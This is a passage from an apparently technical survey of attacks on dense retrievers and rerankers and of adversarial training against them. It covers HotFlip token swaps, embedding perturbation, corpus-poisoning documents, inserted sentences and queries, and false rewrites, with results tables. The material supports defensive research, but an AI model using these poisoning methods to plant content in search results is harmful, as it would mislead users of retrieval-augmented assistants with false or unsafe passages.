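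PGD takes little compute because it needs no shortlist and no rescoring. One additional gradient computation provides shifts for every token in the batch, including those in the queries. But the shifts may bear little resemblance to actual attacks, because a real swap can move an embedding several times further than $\epsilon$ allows. People also can't read a shifted passage to check that its label still applies, so a large $\epsilon$ could teach the retriever to ignore differences that matter. In the news experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues, training on shifted character embeddings lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 87.4%. That was better than training on random edits but much worse than training on real character swaps.

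### Turning perturbed embeddings into documents

Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, also optimise embeddings but convert the result back into text. Their attack starts from a document in the corpus and looks for one with a similar vector but different words. It needs the retriever's parameters but no queries.

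The method uses two additional models. The reconstruction model learns to recover a document's tokens from the vectors that the retriever computes for them. On text from Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training, it recovered about 99% of tokens. The perturbation model is a small three-layer network that the attack trains from scratch for each document. If $e_d$ stands for the document's token vectors and $\varphi$ for the perturbation model, its loss is

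$$L_{\text{attack}}=\operatorname{MSE}\big(\varphi(e_d),\,e_d\big)-\min(L_{\text{CE}},\,5).$$

The first term is the mean squared distance between the new vectors and the originals, and minimising it keeps them close. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is high when the reconstruction model assigns the original tokens low probability, so subtracting it pushes the text towards different words. Without a cap, the attack could keep lowering its loss by making the original words ever less likely, regardless of the distance. Li and colleagues found that capping $L_{\text{CE}}$ at 5 made the optimisation stable. Finally, the reconstruction model converts the perturbed vectors into tokens. The retriever may encode the resulting text as different vectors, so the attacker still has to test it.

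On queries from the TREC 2019 search benchmark, this took 120 seconds per document, against 512 seconds for an accelerated version of HotFlip on the same hardware. The method was about four times as fast on average across six datasets, but only 1.4 times as fast on Quora, which consists of short questions. These times don't include training the reconstruction model. Each retriever needs its own, and a retriever that changes during training would presumably need a new one from time to time, so the method is better suited to generating a fixed set of attacks.

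The documents were also much closer to ordinary text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage, though they were still nonsense to a reader. The TREC documents averaged 189, compared with 6,033 for HotFlip. Li and colleagues describe the two attacks as comparably effective, but HotFlip got more of its documents into the top ten on all six datasets, including 68% against 43% on the TREC 2019 queries. The two attacks performed almost equally for the top 50.

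Li and colleagues tried adversarial training only briefly. They generated one attack document for each of 7,000 relevant passages and fine-tuned the retriever to treat the generated documents as irrelevant. The attack's success rate fell by 7.9% in relative terms, which would turn a rate of 50% into about 46%. Ranking quality on ordinary queries rose by 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. These gains are small for the computing time required, since generating 7,000 documents at two minutes each would take one GPU more than 230 hours. They tested the fine-tuned retriever only against the same attack. They also report no comparison with fine-tuning on ordinary negatives, so the additional training itself may explain part of the improvement.

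Some of the labels may also have been wrong. GPT-4o-mini judged that about a quarter of the TREC documents still expressed the same information as the originals. In a sample of 30 documents, human experts judged this to be true of 7%, compared with 17% for GPT-4o-mini. Even at the experts' rate, several hundred of the 7,000 examples would have trained the retriever to reject passages that had kept their meaning.

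### Single edits in training, long searches in testing

A strong search is too slow to run on every training example. With the faster HotFlip code, each step takes about 0.06 seconds, so 5,000 steps take five minutes. Attacking one passage for every training pair in MS MARCO would take one GPU about five years, and the retriever would have changed long before the attacks were finished. Tamber and colleagues therefore make a single edit per passage. Even so, training with random edits, HotFlip, PGD and inserted text together took about 20 hours on one H100 GPU for their retriever and 40 hours on four H100s for their reranker.

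The search used in testing keeps the 16 most successful versions of a passage, tries 16 further edits on each, and repeats this up to 512 times, for a maximum of about 131,000 scored versions. To move an irrelevant passage into first place against a retriever with no adversarial training, the search needed 16 HotFlip swaps on average, or 63 random edits. A single edit makes only a small part of that change, and it can't combine edits that have no effect separately but work well together.

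Making several edits at once doesn't fully solve this. In training, Ebrahimi and colleagues changed 20% of the characters in each text at once, using a single gradient. The gradient estimates the effect of each change as if the rest of the text stayed the same, so the estimates become less accurate when the changes are made together. Their test attack recomputed the gradient after every change and considered several alternatives in parallel. They consider this difference between the training and test attacks the main reason that the test attack still fooled the trained classifier 69% of the time.

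Single edits can still be useful training examples. If a retriever learns not to reward any one of them, an attacker should need more of them to reach the top of the ranking. This slows the attack but may not stop it, and in a short test a slowed attack can look like a stopped one. Tamber and colleagues found that training appeared to help much more when the attack search was limited to 128 steps than when it ran in full.

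### Inserted sentences and queries

Inserted text is as easy to produce as random edits. For sentence injection, Tamber and colleagues add an unrelated sentence from MS MARCO or Wikipedia to the start, middle or end of a passage. They use only sentences of 30 to 300 characters that contain a verb and a noun, and set some aside for testing so that the retriever can't do well on the test by memorising them. For query injection, they copy the query into an irrelevant passage. They don't do this to relevant passages in training, because a passage that answers the query should still rank highly even if it repeats the query.

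Without adversarial training, inserting an unrelated sentence raised a relevant passage's score 31% of the time with the retriever and 21% with the reranker. Copying the query into an irrelevant passage ranked it first only 4% of the time with the retriever and 3% with the reranker. Those low rates are for single attempts, and an attacker can choose a promising passage and try several wordings. The training examples use sentences the program draws at random, so they represent a less selective attacker. They also leave the original words unchanged, so they don't train the retriever to handle token swaps.

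### Passages rewritten by a language model

A language model can rewrite passages fluently, and the developers' instructions determine what the retriever should learn from the rewrites. Tamber and colleagues ask for paraphrases, which should score about the same as the originals. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) ask for false versions, which should rank below the originals. Some of these false versions add invented statements, others reverse key facts, and the rest introduce misleading reasoning steps. The team produced 300 of them for Natural Questions and 3,700 for a medical search dataset.

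Rewriting doesn't require access to the retriever, so developers can generate the passages once and reuse them with any model. Each passage takes one language-model generation, which uses far more compute than a random edit but involves no search. However, nothing steers the rewrites towards the retriever's mistakes, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their passages may therefore be weaker than real attacks.

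The labels need checking here too. A passage with an invented statement added at the end may still contain the correct answer, and a reversed fact may have nothing to do with the query. In the cleaning example, a rewrite that gets the year of bleach's discovery wrong would still answer the question correctly, so training a retriever to reject it would teach the retriever to reject useful passages.

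### Comparing the methods

No single method covers every attack in the company search assistant's threat model. The company could add random edits, single HotFlip swaps and inserted queries to every training batch, and generate false rewrites once and reuse them. The full HotFlip search is better saved for testing. The GPU times in the table are only a rough guide because they come from different hardware and documents of different lengths.

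| Method | Cost per example | Access to the retriever | Fluency | Attack family covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random edit | Negligible | None | Original text with one error | Character and word edits |
| One HotFlip swap | One gradient, plus any rescoring | Parameters | Original text with one odd token | Token edits |
| Full HotFlip search | About 15 minutes on a GPU for 50 tokens | Parameters | Gibberish | Token edits |
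| PGD on embeddings | One additional gradient for a whole batch | Parameters | Produces no text | None directly; closest to token edits |
| Continuous-space generation | About 2 minutes on a GPU, plus training a reconstruction model | Parameters | Low perplexity, but nonsense to readers | Token edits throughout a document |
| Inserted sentence or query | Negligible | None | Readable but out of place | Inserted text |
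| Language-model rewrite | One generation | None | Fluent | Fluent false passages, if the instructions ask for them |

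## Training retrievers and rerankers to resist altered text

Developers must decide how the model should score attack examples. Nobody knows the correct similarity score for an advertisement with one odd token in it, so the training relies on comparisons. For example, the altered advertisement should score no higher than the original. Tamber and colleagues, whose attacks the previous section described, built several training methods on such comparisons and tested each one against attacks it wasn't designed for. They say nobody had done this before for retrievers and rerankers. Earlier work mostly trained against one kind of change at a time. ICML, a large machine learning conference, lists the Tamber paper among its 2026 posters.

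### Earlier training on shifted vectors and synonyms

*Adversarial Sampling and Training for Semi-Supervised Information Retrieval* (2018) argued that search models share a weakness with image classifiers. Much of a neural network behaves almost linearly, so if $x$ is an input vector, $w$ a vector of weights and $\eta$ a small shift, then

$$w\cdot(x+\eta)=w\cdot x+w\cdot\eta.$$

The last term can be large even if no single number in $x$ changes much. For example, if $x$ has 768 dimensions, the weights have an average size of 0.05, and each number in $x$ shifts by 0.01 in the worst direction, the result changes by 0.38. In *A Study on FGSM Adversarial Training for Neural Retrieval*, Lupart and Clinchant (2023) trained retrievers with such shifts, using a one-step relative of PGD. They presented it as an addition to training on typos and synonyms. Tamber and colleagues say the work aimed to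 improve ranking rather than to resist attackers.

Research on deliberate attacks concentrated on synonyms. *PRADA* (2022) introduced an attack that lifts a document in the rankings by replacing important words with synonyms, without access to the model's parameters. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Perturbation-Invariant Adversarial Training for Neural Ranking Models*, then trained rerankers to resist it. They split a ranking model's error under attack into two parts:

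$$R_{\text{robust}}=R_{\text{natural}}+R_{\text{boundary}}.$$

The natural error counts documents that the model ranks wrongly before any attack, and the boundary error counts those it ranks correctly but that a permitted set of synonym swaps could move. Measuring the boundary error directly would require the correct position of every document, which search datasets don't provide. Liu and colleagues proved that the boundary error can't exceed the rate at which swaps change the model's own ranking, a rate developers can measure without labels. Their method therefore adds a penalty for differences between the ranked lists before and after an attack.

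They generated attacks for 100,000 training queries, with ten documents per query and up to 20 swaps per document. The table shows their results for a reranker based on BERT, an older language model. An attack succeeds here if the document moves up at all, even from 60th place to 59th.

| Training | Attack success | MRR@10 without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 92.1% | 0.3831 |
| Random synonyms | 63.2% | 0.3705 |
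| Attacked documents added to the training data | 55.1% | 0.3743 |
| Penalty on changes to the ranked list | 36.1% | 0.3892 |

Training on random synonyms, which involves no search for weak points, achieved more than three quarters of the reduction that training on real attacks did. Both methods made ordinary ranking slightly worse, while the penalty on the ranked list made it slightly better. All of these figures come from the attack used in training. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave unseen attacks to future work.

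### Penalties for altered text

Tamber and colleagues start from the ordinary contrastive loss given earlier, written $L_{\text{base}}$ below. They use only the irrelevant passages chosen for each query, and none from the rest of the batch.

For random edits, HotFlip swaps and inserted sentences, they make one altered version $p'$ of every passage in the batch and add a squared hinge penalty:

$$H=\max\big(0,\;s(q,p')-s(q,p)\big)^2.$$

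The penalty is zero unless the altered text outscores its original. The total loss is the base loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight $w$.

Suppose a HotFlip swap raises the cleaning-spray advertisement's score from 0.80 to 0.83 for the question about dangerous mixtures. The unweighted penalty is $0.03^2=0.0009$, far below the base loss of 0.13 in the earlier example. The retriever's medium HotFlip weight of $2^9=512$ raises the penalty to 0.46, well above the base loss. A score rise of 0.01 would add only 0.05, because the penalty grows with the square of the rise. Random edits usually move the score much less, which may be why their medium weight is $2^{16}=65{,}536$. At that weight, a rise of 0.002 adds 0.26. The reranker's medium weight is only 2 for both kinds of edit, probably because its scores spread over a wider range than cosine similarities do.

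This penalty doesn't depend on relevance labels, because an odd token shouldn't raise the score of any passage, relevant or not. Mislabelled negatives therefore matter less here than in ordinary retriever training. But the penalty applies only to score increases, so a retriever can satisfy it by marking down damaged text, including a useful support ticket with a typo. The base loss only partly prevents this, since most of its passages are clean.

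Inserted queries need a different rule. Tamber and colleagues compare the altered irrelevant passage with the relevant passage instead of with its own original:

$$H_q=\max\big(0,\;s(q,p^-_{\text{inserted}})-s(q,p^+)\big)^2.$$

If adding the user's question raises the advertisement's score from 0.80 to 0.81, the advertisement stays below the safety passage at 0.82 and incurs no penalty. If the score rises to 0.84, it exceeds the safety passage's by 0.02, which adds a penalty of 0.41 at the medium injection weight of 1,024. Repeating the question can therefore raise a passage's score without penalty, provided it doesn't change which passage ranks higher. Unlike the first penalty, this one needs correct relevance labels.

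For PGD, training minimises the ordinary loss plus the loss on the same batch with shifted token embeddings:

$$L_{\text{PGD}}=L_{\text{base}}(e)+L_{\text{base}}(e+\delta),$$

where $e$ stands for the original embeddings and $\delta$ for the shift. The limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the shift controls the strength of the training.

They also tried penalizing the squared difference between the scores of a passage and its paraphrase. The penalty applies whether the paraphrase scores lower or higher than the original. It did little to improve robustness, and they left it out of the combined recipe.

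The combined recipe applies PGD to the whole batch and picks one other alteration at random for each passage: a random edit, a HotFlip swap or an insertion. For a passage that receives alteration $k$, the loss is roughly

$$L_{\text{base}}(e)+L_{\text{base}}(e+\delta)+2\,w_k H_k.$$

The factor of 2 keeps the penalties in proportion, because the PGD loss already contains two versions of the base loss. The combined recipe doesn't apply every method at full strength. If the three alterations are equally likely, only about a third of the passages in a batch receive a HotFlip swap, compared with all of them in HotFlip-only training.

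### Models, data and attacks

The retriever is E5, a BERT-base model with contrastive pre-training but no fine-tuning on search datasets. The reranker is Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a score. Both train on examples from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with 10% of the examples held back for development. The study includes reward models, which score chatbot answers, as a third kind of scorer.

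Tamber and colleagues defined "medium" training strength as the weight or $\epsilon$ that gives the lowest loss on unattacked development data. The weak and strong settings are at least a factor of two below and above it. Medium strength therefore isn't the most robust setting. The medium models also have an advantage in effectiveness, because each was chosen as the best of several attempts on a closely related measure.

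The attacks use queries from TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, two search benchmarks in which people graded passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). For each query, the attacker edits three passages with grade 0, and an attack succeeds only if the edited passage ranks first. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 291 attacked passages. The attacker uses the search described earlier, with up to 512 steps of 256 candidates each. The search can carry over up to eight versions from the previous step, so a bad round of edits doesn't erase earlier progress.

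Tamber and colleagues count each failed attack as 512 edits when they calculate averages. This makes the averages too low wherever attacks fail, because some of those attacks might have needed thousands of edits and others might never have succeeded.

In the insertion test for query injection, the tester copies the query into every grade-0 passage and counts a success if the passage ranks first. For sentence injection, the tester adds unrelated sentences to grade-3 passages, either directly or with a language model that blends them in, and counts any rise in score as a success.

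### Results at medium strength

The table gives the attack success rate, with the average number of edits in brackets for attacks that use a search. "Masked-model swaps" are replacements suggested by a masked language model. Effectiveness is average nDCG@10 over 12 search datasets. This score runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the most relevant passages are placed highest in the top ten.

| Model and training | HotFlip | Random edits | Masked-model swaps | Query injection | Sentence injection | Effectiveness |
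|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retriever, none | 100% (16.2) | 99.7% (62.7) | 100% (33.9) | 4.31% | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, random edits | 100% (20.3) | 94.8% (161) | 100% (38.5) | 3.48% | 29.5% | 57.4 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 100% (18.4) | 99.7% (66.4) | 100% (35.2) | 3.74% | 30.2% | 56.8 |
| Retriever, PGD | 100% (17.4) | 98.6% (80.2) | 100% (36.2) | 3.99% | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Retriever, injection | 100% (16.0) | 99.3% (63.8) | 100% (33.9) | 1.70% | 10.2% | 57.0 |
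| Retriever, combined | 100% (24.2) | 93.5% (163) | 100% (44.0) | 1.28% | 10.4% | 57.7 |
| Reranker, none | 97.9% (61.8) | 94.2% (122) | 93.8% (87.6) | 3.08% | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Reranker, random edits | 95.2% (106) | 75.6% (270) | 90.7% (115) | 3.05% | 23.0% | 62.1 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 88.3% (178) | 85.2% (202) | 91.4% (111) | 2.96% | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Reranker, PGD | 97.6% (76.2) | 91.1% (168) | 94.9% (90.9) | 3.29% | 20.1% | 62.2 |
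| Reranker, injection | 100% (52.4) | 96.2% (112) | 95.9% (82.5) | 0.03% | 0.20% | 61.9 |
| Reranker, combined | 94.5% (151) | 80.8% (273) | 92.4% (116) | 0.03% | 0.32% | 62.4 |

Combined training made HotFlip attacks on the retriever about 50% longer but didn't stop any of them. It helped the reranker more, raising the average HotFlip attack from 62 edits to 151, although 94.5% of attacks still succeeded.

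Surprisingly, training on random edits at medium strength made the retriever more resistant to HotFlip than HotFlip training did (20.3 edits against 18.4), and random edits need no gradients. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each method's strength depends on its own development loss, so medium strength may not be equal for both. For the reranker, HotFlip training worked much better against HotFlip attacks. Still, a developer with little computing power could reasonably begin with random edits.

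Combined training worked most clearly against inserted sentences, cutting the attack success rate from 21.1% to 0.32% for the reranker, but only from 31.2% to 10.4% for the retriever. A likely reason for the difference is that only the reranker processes the query and passage together, so it can learn to discount a sentence unrelated to the query. If an inserted sentence changes the retriever's vector for the passage at all, the new vector is closer than the old one to some possible query, such as one whose vector points in exactly the same direction. A retriever could therefore resist insertions for every possible query only by giving both versions of the passage the same vector.

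Tamber and colleagues appear to have been the first to train retrievers and rerankers to resist inserted text, though the weakness was already known. *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models* (2024) recounts earlier experiments in which adding irrelevant text to the end of a document made neural retrievers rank it above the original.

However, inserted text can still reach users even if it doesn't raise a page's score. Suppose someone with access to the company wiki adds an advertisement to the best page on hotel bookings. If the page's score falls by 0.001, the attack has failed by the study's definition, but the page probably still ranks first and the advertisement still reaches the language model. Injection training keeps such text from being rewarded with a higher score, but to keep it out of the results, the company would have to filter passages or control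 who can edit them.

Ordinary ranking quality didn't fall on average, whereas Liu and colleagues saw losses when they added attacked documents to the training data. The reranker with combined training did better on 10 of the 12 datasets. The retriever's gain of 0.7 points was less even. Almost half of it came from one dataset of climate claims, where the score rose from 31.3 to 35.4, while scores fell by a point on finance questions and on scientific claims. Differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be chance variation between training runs.

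An average score can also hide a large drop on one dataset. With PGD at its strong setting, the retriever's average rose from 57.0 to 57.3, but its score on Natural Questions fell from 51.6 to 42.5. A company should therefore test the hardened model on its own queries, because its users may ask the kind of question on which the model got worse.

### How far training carries over to other attacks

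To measure robustness transfer, Tamber and colleagues trained each model at no, weak, medium and strong settings of one method, then calculated a Spearman correlation between the strength of training and robustness to each attack. This correlation uses only the order of the results. With four settings and no ties,

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{4(4^2-1)}=1-\frac{\sum d^2}{10},$$

where $d$ is the difference between a setting's rank by strength and its rank by the result.

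With random-edit training of the reranker, sentence injection succeeds on average 21.1%, 28.9%, 23.0% and 23.4% of the time as training strength increases. These rates rank 1, 4, 2 and 3 from lowest to highest, so they differ from the training-strength ranks by 0, 2, 1 and 1. The squared differences sum to 6, which gives a rank correlation of $\rho=0.4$, so stronger training goes with somewhat more successful injections. Tamber and colleagues report 0.32 because they use results for individual queries instead of averages.

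The table below reverses the signs for injection attacks, so a positive number always means that stronger training went with better robustness.

| Model and attack | Random-edit training | HotFlip training | PGD training | Injection training | Paraphrase training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Retriever, random edits | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Retriever, HotFlip | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
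| Retriever, masked-model swaps | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Retriever, sentence injection | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Retriever, query injection | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Reranker, random edits | 0.94 | 0.59 | 0.68 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Reranker, HotFlip | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Reranker, masked-model swaps | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reranker, sentence injection | −0.32 | −0.05 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
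| Reranker, query injection | −0.03 | 0.12 | −0.20 | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Training on one kind of edit usually helped against other kinds, but it helped much less reliably against insertions, especially for the reranker. This may be because a model that has learned to ignore odd tokens inside a passage has not been trained on normal sentences in the wrong place. Training on insertions did little against edits.

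The correlations measure how consistently robustness rises, not by how much. Random-edit training has a correlation of 0.97 with the retriever's resistance to random edits and 0.87 with its resistance to HotFlip. At the strong setting, the average number of edits per attack rose from 63 to 263 for random edits, but only from 16 to 24 for HotFlip. Likewise, PGD training has a correlation of 0.58 with resistance to sentence injection, but even at the strong setting it lowered the attack's success rate only from 31.2% to 27.0%.

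A correlation near zero can also hide harm. For injection training and HotFlip attacks on the reranker, the correlation is −0.06. Yet at all three training strengths, the reranker was easier to attack than with no adversarial training, and HotFlip needed 15% to 22% fewer edits. The correlation is near zero because the harm didn't grow steadily with training strength. Tamber and colleagues don't explain the cause. In the combined recipe, the edit training more than offset the harm.

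Masked-model swaps are the fairest test of whether resistance transfers between kinds of edit, because even the combined recipe didn't include them in training. Attacks using these swaps needed 30% more edits against the retriever trained with the combined recipe and 32% more against the reranker. For the attacks included in its training, the increases were 49% to 160%. So some resistance carried over, but less than tests on familiar attacks would suggest. The drop in the reranker's success rate from 93.8% to 92.4% is about four passages out of 291 and could be chance.

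Some of these successful swaps may not be real failures. Tamber and colleagues note that a masked language model often suggests words that fit the context, so small changes in score may be reasonable. They also didn't test synonym swaps like those in *PRADA*, so their results and those of Liu and colleagues don't show which training works better against that attack.

Training against only one kind of attack protects less than its best result suggests, because attackers can switch methods. At the strong setting, training on random edits cut their success rate against the reranker from 94% to 30%, but HotFlip still succeeded 92% of the time and masked-model swaps 89%. Masked-model swaps need only the reranker's scores, so even an attacker without access to its parameters would lose little by switching to them.

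### What near-total success rates mean

Tamber and colleagues argue that high attack success rates shouldn't count as evidence that the training failed. Almost any model can be fooled with a large enough search budget, so it is more useful to compare how much work the attack takes. They illustrate this by running random edits against the retriever with two budgets. The smaller search keeps eight versions of the text, tries eight edits on each and stops after 128 steps, so it scores at most about 8,000 versions. The larger search allows about 131,000.

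| Retriever | Smaller search | Larger search |
|---|---:|---:|
| No adversarial training | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Strong random-edit training | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Training prevents 87% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed under the smaller search, but 22% under the larger one. The trained model is the same in both cases, so an attack success rate means little unless the search budget is reported with it.

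The number of edits an attack needs is a sound way to compare two models. An untrained retriever and one with combined training both have a HotFlip success rate of 100%, and only the number of edits shows that the second is harder to attack. But the second isn't necessarily secure, because whether the extra edits protect anyone depends on what limits the attacker.

An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can run the search on their own computer, so it hardly matters that going from 16 steps to 24 raises the work from about 4,000 scored versions to about 6,000. The increase is also well within the limits researchers usually assume, since Li and colleagues let their attacker choose all 50 tokens of a planted passage. For such an attacker, the 100% success rate is the more informative number. Another 2,000 submissions could be a serious obstacle if the attacker had to submit every version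 to the live system, but an attacker who has only the system's responses can't use HotFlip.

Extra edits could also make attacks easier to detect. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2026) note in *VerTox* that repeated word substitution can make text less fluent, so simple filters for improbable text can catch it. In an 80-token passage, 16 swaps change a fifth of the tokens and 24 change nearly a third, so a filter might miss a passage with 16 swaps but catch one with 24. Tamber and colleagues didn't test this, and a passage with 16 random-looking tokens may already be odd enough to catch. A filter would probably help least against masked-model swaps, since they produce more natural text.

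The number of edits an attacker needs also depends on the target. In the study, a passage has to reach first place, but a planted passage in a RAG system may only need to reach the top five, which should take fewer edits. But the study tests attacks on the retriever and reranker separately. An attacker facing both has to write a passage that the retriever returns and the reranker then ranks highly, which could take more edits than either attack alone.

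Fine-tuning would also make the company assistant's retriever private, unless someone leaked it. An attacker would then have to optimise passages against the original, public version and hope that they also worked on the hardened one. Zhong and colleagues found that passages rarely transferred even between closely related retrievers, so keeping the weights private could protect the company more than the eight extra edits do. Tamber and colleagues attacked each trained model directly, so their results don't show how much of the protection would come from adversarial training and how much from private weights.

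## Training retrievers to rank down false or unsafe passages

Training a retriever against odd tokens and stray sentences doesn't help with fluent false passages, such as a page claiming that bleach and ammonia are safe to mix. To rank that page below a correct one, the retriever would have to distinguish true pages from false ones, but its ordinary training data labels pages only by relevance.

Several groups have tried to close this gap by training retrievers on false or toxic passages. Their results are hard to interpret because a retriever can do well on such training by learning either something about falsehood or just the style of the false passages. A retriever that learned only the style would fail to rank down false passages written differently.

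### What a retriever can know about truth

A dense retriever computes a passage's vector from the passage's text, and that text alone doesn't determine whether the passage is true. "The hotel allowance is £150" may be true in March and false in April, but the retriever gives it the same vector in both months. Training can therefore use only facts the model learned in pre-training and features of the writing that happen to correlate with falsehood in the training data.

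The vectors also depend heavily on wording. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a deployed check that used cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. The check missed all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned an order to withhold a study drug into an order to administer it, with a similarity of 0.961. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the best two encoders gave the paraphrase the higher similarity in 79% to 90% of comparisons. This suggests that the vectors can contain some information about meaning, though the test sets were small and the repairs Frias tried failed on text from a separate writing session.

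Ordinary retrievers can rank a passage that doesn't answer the query above one that does. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built documents that were short, repeated the names in the query and matched its wording, but didn't answer it. When they combined several of these features, retrievers selected the document with the answer less than 10% of the time.

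There is some evidence that facts from pre-training influence retrieval. Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026), in *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, compared pairs of sentences that were identical except for the answer they named. For each pair they computed

$$x=\log P(\text{usual answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\log P(\text{alternative}\mid\text{prompt}),$$

which measures how much more likely the retriever's underlying language model considers the usual answer. They then checked whether a larger $x$ went with a larger gap between the two retrieval scores. It did for all eight retrievers, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52.

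This preference could help against lies about well-known facts, such as the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia. But it is a preference for familiar answers, and it persisted even when all the answers compared were correct. It also raised the scores of sentences that named the expected answer but were about something else. If the facts have changed since pre-training, it favours the outdated page. It doesn't help with facts absent from the model's training data, such as a company's hotel allowance.

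A retriever may learn to recognize the style of poisoned passages rather than their false or unsafe content, especially if all the poisoned passages in its training data come from one recipe. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) found this problem in filters that screen passages after retrieval. PoisonedRAG's code puts the target question at the start of every passage it plants. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted only the question, 93% of the passages still reached the results for their target, but one filter's miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. A scorer they trained themselves caught every poisoned passage in a medical test where the poisoned passages were shorter than the clean ones, but it missed 99% of them after they were padded to normal length with shuffled words.

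### RAGuard: training on false rewrites

RAGuard, the system by Kumar and colleagues, trains a retriever on the three kinds of false rewrite described earlier: invented additions, reversed facts and misleading reasoning. (The filter in the PoisonedRAG test above is also named RAGuard, but it is a separate system.) The retriever is MiniLM, a small sentence encoder. Each training example is a triple of a query $q$, its correct passage $d^+$ and a negative passage $d^-$. In 30% of the triples, the negative is a false rewrite of the correct passage. In the rest, it is a random passage from the corpus. The loss is

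$$L=\max\big(0,\;s(q,d^-)-s(q,d^+)+0.2\big).$$

If the correct passage scores 0.80 and its false rewrite 0.78, the loss is $0.78-0.80+0.2=0.18$. The loss is zero only when the correct passage scores at least 0.2 higher, as with scores of 0.80 and 0.60.

It is hard to give two nearly identical passages similarities of 0.80 and 0.60 to the same query. These correspond to angles of about 37° and 53° from the query, so the two passages' vectors must be at least 16° apart, and their similarity to each other can be no higher than 0.96. The two drug instructions in the audit by Frias, at 0.961, would be slightly too similar. Training therefore has to separate the vectors of passages that share a topic and most of their words.

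The retriever may rank false passages lower because of their style rather than their inaccuracy. In every poisoned triple, the correct passage is the original text and the false one is a language model's rewrite, so a retriever that ranked all machine-written text lower would satisfy the loss equally well. Developers could remove this correlation by adding accurate rewrites from the same language model to the training data and labelling them relevant. If the trained retriever ranked such rewrites lower too, it would have learned style. Kumar and colleagues do not report testing this.

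They trained a separate classifier to tell correct passages from false ones by their text. On Natural Questions it found only about 22% of the false passages, although roughly 85% of those it flagged were false. Some rewrites therefore have recognisable features, but the classifier could not distinguish most of them from the originals. This suggests that a retriever relying on style alone would miss most of them.

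The table gives results on Natural Questions for two retrievers, one trained only on clean triples and the other on the mixture with false rewrites. An attack succeeds if a false passage ranks above the correct one and misleads the language model. The percentages cover only questions for which the search returned a poisoned passage, and the counts are calculated from the reported rates.

| Share of poisoned examples | Questions open to attack | Attack success, clean training | Attack success, adversarial training |
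|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 33 | 6.1% (2) | 9.1% (3) |
| 10% | 69 | 10.1% (7) | 7.2% (5) |
| 20% | 139 | 2.9% (4) | 6.5% (9) |
| 30% | 190 | 5.3% (10) | 6.8% (13) |

Adversarial training reduced attack success only at the 10% level, and that improvement amounts to two questions. The standard error of the difference between two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ questions, is approximately

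$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For 10.1% and 7.2% with $n=69$, the standard error is 4.8 percentage points, well above the observed gain of 2.9. Even with 190 questions, the largest number in any of the four conditions, it would be 2.9 points, as large as the gain. The formula treats the two sets of results as independent, but both retrievers answered the same questions, so the true standard error may be somewhat smaller. Kumar and colleagues also ran each condition with only one random seed, so they can't separate the effect of the method from chance variation between training runs. The increases at the other three levels are just as uncertain. The experiment gives no good reason to think the training made attacks harder, though it doesn't show that it made them easier.

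On NFCorpus, a medical search dataset outside the retriever's training domain, attack success was 0.8% with clean training and 0.7% with adversarial training. The comparison covers 2,481 queries, but both retrievers found the correct document in the top five only about 2% of the time, so it is weak evidence about whether adversarial training helps.

Ordinary retrieval did improve. With 10% poisoning, the share of questions with the correct passage in the top five rose from 25.9% to 31.9%. The false rewrites may have helped only because they were hard negatives. A random passage often already scores more than 0.2 below the correct one, in which case the loss is zero and the retriever learns nothing from the triple. The clean-trained retriever was trained only on such easy examples. A comparison with hard but accurate negatives would show whether falsehood contributed anything. The figures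 also cover all 1,000 questions in the dataset, probably including those used in training, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the retriever may have memorised some of the correct passages.

### RAGuard's second layer: removing one passage at a time

RAGuard adds a second layer after retrieval that measures how much each passage influences the answer. The language model first answers from all $k$ retrieved passages, then $k$ more times, leaving out a different passage each time. This takes $k+1$ calls to the model, or six for five passages. The layer doesn't need labels for true or false passages or access to the retriever's parameters.

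Each passage $i$ gets the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+0.5\,\max(0,\Delta H_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the cosine similarity between the answer generated with all the passages and the answer generated without passage $i$. The second term, $\Delta H_i$, is how much the model's uncertainty drops when passage $i$ is removed, estimated from the probabilities of the words the model generates. The filter removes the passage with the highest score.

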